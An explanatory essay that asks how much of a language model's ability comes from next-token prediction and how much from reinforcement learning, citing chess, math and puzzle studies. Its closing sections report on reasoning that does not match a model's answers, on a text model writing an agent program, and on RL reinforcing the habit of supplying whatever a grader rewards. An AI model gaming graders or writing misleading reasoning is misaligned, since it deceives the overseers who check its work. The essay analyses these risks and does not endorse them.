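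He also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. If a model forecasts the outcome of a news story better when it first writes out a person's step-by-step reasoning, some of its ability comes from copying useful steps that people take. A model that mostly works like this could be very useful without knowing much that the people it learned from didn't.

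Other commenters accepted that a perfect predictor would have to be superhuman but saw no reason to think existing architectures could come close with realistic amounts of data and computing power. One said that prediction is sure to fail in some cases, because a perfect predictor would have to name the prime factors of a long encryption key. Another answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim of impossibility, not forecasting perfect prediction. That defence is fair, but it doesn't settle how far a predictor trained on realistic data will surpass the people it learned from.

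### Structure that no single author knew

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, proposes that what a model can learn is limited by how much its data as a whole reveals about "the conditional structure of the universe", meaning how things in the world depend on each other. The limit is not set by the most capable person who contributed to the data. The random taxi rides in Manhattan are a small example, since no single ride covered the city but the model trained on them learned an accurate map.

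janus's own example is the Decision Transformer, which learns from records of attempts at a task that include the score each attempt achieved. A user can then ask it to continue a record with a high score. janus reports that this matched the best methods of its kind even when the recorded attempts were random. A predictor can therefore generate behaviour better than most of its data if the data marks which behaviour was good and the prompt asks for it. The essay adds that extracting such knowledge may not be easy.

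Two readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether this would work in chess. One, titotal, imagined a future GPT trained on every game between humans and no computer games. It might understand Magnus Carlsen brilliantly, titotal thought, but it would have learned to play human chess, and the chess engine Stockfish would crush it. Shlomi answered that if the records named the winner before the moves, a user could get superhuman play from a good enough predictor by telling it that White wins. But White also wins many games because Black blunders, so telling the predictor that White wins would not necessarily produce strong play.

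### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, directly tested whether a predictor can outperform the people it learned from. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of human chess games from the website Lichess, character by character. The three models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. They received no board, rules or player ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

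The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. The usual formula changes each probability p to:

p^(1/τ) / (the sum of p^(1/τ) over all the options)

At a temperature τ of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely option. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the parameters, so it adds no knowledge to the model.

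At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,450. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point advantage scores about 93% against the weaker player. The model trained on players rated up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. Both models surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them at any temperature.

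Zhang and her colleagues' theory explains why temperature matters. Suppose k players contribute equally to the data in every position, and fᵢ is the way player i chooses moves. A perfect predictor learns their average, f̄. If R measures the average quality of the moves, then:

R(f̄) = (1/k) × Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so under these assumptions the ceiling argument provably holds for a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1. Picking the most likely move removes that limit, because the predictor then follows a vote among the people it learned from instead of reproducing their average performance.

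### How a vote cancels errors

Suppose three weak players, Ann, Ben and Cal, face the same four positions. In each of the first three positions, a different player blunders. In the fourth, all three fall for the same trap.

| Position | Ann | Ben | Cal | Sampling at temperature 1 | Most likely move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good move | Good move | Blunder | Good two times in three | Good move |
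| 2 | Good move | Blunder | Good move | Good two times in three | Good move |
| 3 | Blunder | Good move | Good move | Good two times in three | Good move |
| 4 | Blunder | Same blunder | Same blunder | Never good | Same blunder |

Each of the three players finds a good move in two of the four positions. A perfect predictor of their moves, sampled at a temperature of 1, also plays a good move half the time. If it always picks the most likely move, it finds a good move in three of the four positions, which is more than any of the players. It still blunders in the fourth position every time, because none of the players found a good move there.

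Adding more independent voters makes the majority more reliable when each voter is usually right, and less reliable when each is usually wrong. Suppose 101 players choose independently between two moves. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%.

The chess results fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's average chance of winning after a move, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to about 40%. The chance changed little in most positions but rose by more than five percentage points in a few. We would expect this pattern if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different places. Lowering the temperature also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but that test didn't compare the models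 with the people who wrote their training text.

The researchers suggest that the third model failed because the moves of the players it learned from were less varied. They argue that a 1,000-rated player may resemble a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player in the same way. They did find less variety in the stronger group's games, but the explanation is tentative because they could measure variety only in positions that came up often, mostly in openings and endgames.

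They also warned that their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that are beyond any human expert. The first model's teachers played most of the good moves it needed, just not consistently. Voting can't supply a move that none of them would consider, or correct a belief that nearly all of them share.

### When the best author is in the minority

A vote can also lose knowledge that one of the voters had. If Ann sees a brilliant sacrifice but Ben and Cal both choose the same ordinary move, the most likely move is the ordinary one. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) argue that chess models trained on pooled games have this problem because they blend different styles and suppress rare but effective strategies.

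Their alternative further trains copies of one chess model, each on the games of a single grandmaster. It then joins five of the copies into one network, with a component that learns which copies to use as the game develops. The combined network played better against Stockfish than any of the separate copies or the models trained on pooled games. It also has more parameters than a single copy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the players apart.

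The same experiment shows that a small predictor can play better than the weak players it learned from but far worse than the strong ones, even on a task as narrow as chess. The grandmasters' games had an average rating of 2,817, yet the separate copies scored only around 60% against Stockfish's weakest setting, counting a draw as half a win. Something other than the players' level limited these networks.

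Picking the most popular move among weak players is also a poor substitute for learning from better games. In *CHSM8* (2026), a newer transformer trained only to predict moves played 200 games against the older model trained only on players rated up to 1,500. Both models chose their most likely legal move, and the newer one won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7. *CHSM8* says a large gap was to be expected because the older model had learned only from weaker players.

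### Combining what different people know

Ann, Ben and Cal all comment on the same questions, but most writers don't. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when writers know different things. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated writer a mixture of true and false beliefs, and trained language models on the paragraphs these writers produced. Because the facts were invented, the models couldn't have learned them earlier.

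In the first experiment, each author knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such authors answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. This was possible because the authors gave different wrong answers, so the correct answer was usually the most common one even though most authors didn't know it.

Real people often share misconceptions, so a second experiment gave each author particular areas of expertise. The authors knew as little as 1% of the facts, but they wrote more about what they knew. With enough authors, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy. Here it didn't need errors to cancel. It needed lawyers to write about law more often than everyone else did. For two authors a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both only if the following average over the test questions is positive:

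(a's accuracy − b's accuracy) × (a's share of the text − b's share of the text)

The product is positive when the author who knows more about a question also writes more about it. If the authors who know least write the most, a predictor trained on their collected writing could therefore be worse than the best-informed author in the collection.

The first two experiments used questions that someone could already answer, while the third used questions that no single author could. Suppose one author knows where a woman was born, and another knows which river runs through that town. Neither can name the river in the woman's birthplace, but the answer follows from what they know together. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples in which a single author knew both facts. On questions that combined different authors' knowledge, the model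 was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. More varied wording raised this to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact first, it was right more than 60% of the time.

This supports janus's view that the limit is above the level of the best single author. But the model found only part of what its data implied, even though it knew the individual facts almost perfectly, and all the answers followed from what the authors collectively knew. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", in which a model would find a skill that its sources don't provide.

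Training on the games of weak players does little to teach a predictor strong chess. If no player in the data ever makes a certain winning move, giving that move a high probability only raises the loss. By contrast, Yudkowsky's list of primes includes the correct factors, so a model that learned to find them would predict better. The loss therefore rewards knowledge beyond the writers' own only when the text records something they couldn't have worked out themselves, such as the result of an experiment.

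## How much of today's ability comes from prediction, and how much from later training?

Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so no model could have copied one from its training text. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. Some of these results needed little human help. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the unit distance problem as an example of a significant autonomous contribution by AI.

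By October 2026, OpenAI had published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

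If a model trained only to predict had written these proofs, they would refute the toaster argument. But AI companies also train such models with reinforcement learning, so a sceptic can accept every proof and still say that prediction contributed little beyond fluent English. GPT-3 showed that prediction alone can produce some range of abilities, but it couldn't reliably add five-digit numbers. To work out how much each kind of training contributes, we need to know what the later training does to a base model.

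### Learning from checked answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this training in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of imitating chosen answers.

The model attempted each question 16 times. The prompt required it to write out its reasoning before the answer but didn't specify how to reason. A program then compared each final answer with the known one or, for programming questions, ran the code against a set of tests. It gave a reward for a correct answer, none for a wrong one, and an additional reward for using the required format. It did not evaluate the reasoning itself.

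The training program then compared each reward, r, with the others in its group of 16:

A = (r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. Gradient descent then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how much one step can change the model. If only one attempt is correct, its A is about 3.9, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. The process then repeats with new questions.

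If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so A is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore depends on a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored far lower. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative methods, although nobody had given it examples of either.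 Part of the gain came from allowing longer answers, since both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length.

Prediction contributed to the 62.3 points gained during reinforcement learning as well as to the initial 15.6. If DeepSeek had started from random parameters, the model's attempts would have been random strings of tokens, and practically none would have earned a reward to learn from.

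There was also very little feedback. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Marking an attempt right or wrong provides at most 1 bit, so all the marks together provide at most 5.3 million bits, about half the size of the memorised table of three-digit sums described earlier. That is far too little to contain the English and mathematics in R1-Zero's answers, so nearly all of that knowledge must have come from the base model. But a small amount of feedback can still produce a lot of ability. AlphaZero learned to play chess from the rules and the results of its own games, because it could work out the rest by computation.

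### Giving the base model more attempts

A model may fail a problem on its first attempt and solve it on its fiftieth. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes correct answers more frequent, a base model given enough attempts should solve as many problems as the reinforcement-trained model.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. The expected pass@k scores are:

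| Attempts at each problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 32% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. As one model went through this training, its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the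 share it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

With so many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. On AIME, random guessing among the possible whole-number answers would solve a given problem at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one valid solution. Results were similar for programming, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

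Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base models' range. Their evidence includes a measurement of how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, which showed that those answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range. The distilled model they tested beat its base model at every number of attempts. So next-token prediction added new reasoning here where reinforcement learning hadn't, although the stronger model that wrote the solutions had been trained with reinforcement learning.

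*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a smaller study, reports a similar result for easy problems. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the gain from short training came from putting answers in the expected format, but the paper also reports a modest genuine gain in reasoning after a further 2,000 steps.

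If Yue and colleagues are right, their result weakens the toaster argument, even though sceptics sometimes cite it to show that reinforcement learning isn't as impressive as it looks. It implies that the ability to solve competition problems was already there after prediction, though unreliable. But by 2025 the web contained a good deal of writing by post-trained models, so a recent base model may have picked up some of their habits by predicting that writing.

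### Choosing better from what the model already writes

A model is less useful if someone has to read 256 answers to find the correct one, so reliability is a large part of ability. If only further training can make a model reliable, then less of its ability comes from prediction. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to make a base model more reliable without further training.

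Their method favours complete answers to which the base model gives a high probability. It is designed to choose an answer of probability p in proportion to p^α, with α greater than 1. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the choice of one token at a time. In their example, an answer consists of two letters. The model gives "ab" a probability of 0.40, "ba" 0.25 and "bb" 0.25, and it never writes "aa". The remaining 0.10 doesn't affect the comparison. Answers starting with "b" have a total probability of 0.50, so a low temperature favours starting with "b", even though "ab" is the most probable complete answer. With α = 2, "ab" has a weight of 0.16, while "ba" and "bb" together have 0.125, so the new method favours starting with "a".

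There are too many possible answers to weigh them all, so the program writes a stretch of text, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It always keeps the new version if it is better by this standard, and sometimes keeps it even if it isn't. After several rounds of rewriting, it extends the text and repeats the process. The program never checks whether the answer is correct.

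Karan and Du report that this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and beat it on a programming test. The answers also stayed more varied. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on answers that were already likely under the base model, much as picking the most likely move made a chess predictor more reliable than the players it had learned from.

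### Where the two models disagree

A year later, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested several explanations on the same models. It mainly compared Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, with a version the team had trained further using reinforcement learning. This training raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Karan and Du's method didn't reproduce this gain. On AIME it was no better overall than always taking the most likely token, and it was worse for a model twice the size. It helped on MATH-500, but recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across three pairs of models. The AIME answers were long, and the sampler worked poorly on long answers. The share of attempts without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A better sampler might improve these results, but the claim that a base model's own probabilities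 are enough looks much weaker on hard problems.

The researchers then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. The two differed at about 4% of tokens. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the trained model's gain over the base model.

The first word accounted for some of this. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same was enough alone to raise its accuracy to 13.2%. The trained model's later choices contributed more. When the researchers kept "Alright" but used the base model's own most likely token where the two models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the trained model's choices were better as well as more decisive.

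Those choices were hard to imitate with simple rules. Reinforcement learning had made the model write "Wait" much more often, usually just before checking a step. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" after certain formulas, accuracy fell to 4.5%, less than half the unaided base model's. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model seems to have learned, among other things, when a check is worthwhile, which a fixed rule can't capture.

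This result shows that the base model could carry out most of the reasoning once the borrowed tokens guided it. We can't conclude that prediction accounts for 96% of the ability, because an early borrowed token affects everything the base model writes afterwards, and choosing which 4% of tokens to borrow takes a fully trained model. The combined answers were also nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

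Zhang and colleagues also repeated Yue's comparison. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model no longer led. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, though the combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices therefore had some value that its own pass@k score did not reflect. One likely reason is that training had made its answers too similar. Across sixteen attempts, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model.

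### New procedures from old parts

Other researchers think reinforcement learning can add abilities, letting a model solve problems that its base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training does this for some problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that this happens because training improves steps the model can already do, and the improved steps combine into solutions the base model never produced.

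For example, suppose a problem takes 30 steps, and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in five attempts. The base model could already do each step, but nobody would have said it could solve the problem. So whether the training "added" an ability or "sharpened" one depends partly on how we define those words.

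In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a puzzle in which they could check every step, to see whether anything more than sharpening happens. The puzzle's rules replace a letter with a short string, or the string with the letter. For example, "dff" can become "b". They trained a transformer from scratch to predict long chains of single replacements. Then, using reinforcement learning, they gave it a long string to reduce to one particular letter and rewarded it only for ending on that letter in the right format.

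On the harder problems, reducing the string one replacement at a time would take more than the 256 tokens the model could write. It had to find valid shortcuts that did several replacements at once, and the training chains contained none. For instance, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step.

Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 problems, the base model solved 17.5% of them and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning on only the three easier levels, the model solved problems at both of the hardest levels within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at single replacements and only later began to combine them. By the end, most of the combinations it used were ones it had found earlier and kept.

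The same experiment also tested an imitation method, which used the same puzzles but trained the model by next-token prediction on only its successful attempts. This worked faster than reinforcement learning at first, then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that did no harm, and imitation copies that step along with the valid ones. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

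Prediction still mattered a great deal. Models whose original training text rarely had several reductions in a row never learned to use shortcuts reliably, even when the text had as many reductions in total. Abdulsalam and his co-authors say that the base model "provides the ingredients" and that reinforcement learning "builds the procedures". They got similar results when they taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. Given 16 attempts per circuit, the trained model solved between 4 and 27 of 40 circuits at the levels that required shortcuts. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. In seven of nine cases, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required.

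These findings are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, who tested ordinary training runs on problems that base models could sometimes solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that such training gets no signal from a problem the model never solves, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most need new reasoning. It argues that a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones, can extend the range of problems a model solves. The easier problems in the puzzle probably served as such a curriculum.

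The evidence suggests that short reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities reliable, while longer or better-designed training can also build new procedures from parts learned through prediction. How this applies to the systems that proved theorems in 2026 is unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers can't give a base version 1,024 attempts at the same theorem.

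### What to call the result

In The Argument, Piper argues that later training deserves most of the credit. To show this, she told GPT-2 to answer a history question in iambic pentameter. It treated the instruction as part of a document and continued with a story about a Mrs Taylor's letters. Claude wrote a poem, though not a very good one. Piper also notes that current models can write grammatical text that is as surprising as possible when asked. She thinks prediction is better described as something these models can do than as what they are.

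The request for surprising text is weaker evidence than it seems, because a good predictor will expect an odd sentence if the document announces that the next one will be very odd. Unlike GPT-2, some modern base models can solve competition problems given enough attempts.

Her description of Claude at work is stronger evidence. Claude was modifying a video game for her when the game crashed. She told Claude a screenshot of the error was on her computer, and it found the file, read the message and fixed the fault while she did something else. There would be no particular reason to expect any of this from a model that only continued documents.

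One of Piper's readers replied that models at every stage are next-token predictors, that later training only shifts their probabilities, and that almost all the information is in the base model. The reader is probably right about the information, since DeepSeek's training used only a small amount of feedback. But a shift in probabilities can raise a score from 15.6% to 77.9%, so the change in behaviour still matters. AGI Friday responds more simply, accepting the label "next-token predictor" but denying that it implies any limit.

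### Imitation and experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a deeper objection to prediction in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, while an intelligent agent needs to learn what will happen if it acts. Text gives the model no goal of its own, and Sutton thinks that without a goal, the model has no basis for judging one action better than another. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, likewise holds that imitation can't replace learning from experience. Someone who spends a year working out a new field changes a great deal, and a model that copies what they write at the end doesn't acquire the learning process that changed them.

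The puzzle experiment gives this view some support. Gains from imitation levelled off even when the model imitated its own successes, while learning from both successes and failures produced larger gains. R1-Zero also improved through a simple kind of experience, finding out which of its own attempts worked. But it could do so only because a text predictor had given it attempts worth judging, so the strongest version of the objection, that imitation isn't even a useful start, looks wrong.

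The objection is harder to dismiss when it is about continued learning. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once people are using it. It can still learn from its context, as GPT-3 did from examples in a prompt, and keep notes. We don't know whether that can replace years of changing one's mind, and models' success on tasks that last hours doesn't settle the question.

### The toaster argument again

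A sceptic can also apply the toaster argument to reinforcement learning. This training rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic, so by that argument it should have learned only to produce correct answers in those subjects.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1-Zero's limited ability in writing and open-ended questions to the narrow focus of its training. DeepSeek dealt with these problems in a second model, R1, by adding examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and rewards based on which answers people would prefer. The original reward had given the model no reason to keep to one language, since doing so slightly lowered its performance.

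The reasoning itself isn't guaranteed to be sound either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and seeing how the answer changed. It also checked whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The study concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to ensure either property. A model might settle on an answer early and then write several paragraphs that have little to do with it, which matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

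However, the restated argument has the same ambiguity as the original. DeepSeek didn't explicitly reward the model for checking its work, but checking helps it get the right answer, so the reward indirectly led it to check more. DeepSeek also applied this narrow reward to a model that had already gained many abilities from an enormous variety of text, and it kept most of them.

### From text output to harm

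No answer to the question of ability would show that such a system is harmless, though people sometimes infer this from "it only predicts text". A fairly limited system might do a great deal of harm if people connected it to the wrong equipment, and a very capable one might do none.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay written as a story, accepts nearly all the assumptions of the reassuring view. It imagines a text model that has excellent intuition but no wants, no memory between uses and no ability to plan more than a few seconds ahead. Its owner asks for a better way to get a lot of paperclips, and the model answers with a short program that would ask the model for ideas and then carry them out. The program would act as an agent, meaning a system that takes steps towards a goal, even though the model has no goals and wrote the program because it was a good answer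 to the question.

The essay's general point is that a system's answers can be dangerous because they are so effective, even if the system has no hidden motive. For many questions about how to achieve a goal, a very effective answer is a plan or program that pursues that goal. If somebody carries out the plan or runs the program, it matters little that the system only produced text.

The owner in the story reads the program and decides not to run it, so a disaster would require a further mistake. The essay also moves quickly from a useful program to one that improves itself without limit, and its claim that every model will eventually kill people through agents goes far beyond what the story supports. The argument is weakest for a pure predictor, because its training doesn't reward a better answer than the likely author of the text would give, and stronger for a model that reinforcement learning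 has pushed towards whatever works.

People also check a model's output less often than they used to before it takes effect. Piper, for example, didn't read each of Claude's commands before it ran. When software runs a model's output as commands, the output is still text, but it can change files, send messages or spend money. Safety then depends on what the software permits, who supervises it, and what the model tends to do.

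Further training may affect those tendencies in ways its designers didn't choose. Reinforcement learning in more varied environments will plausibly reinforce strategies that work in many of them, because a trick that works in only one of a thousand environments is reinforced far less often than a habit that works in all of them. The case for varied data in prediction is similar. These general habits include checking work carefully, but also working out what the grader rewards and supplying it.
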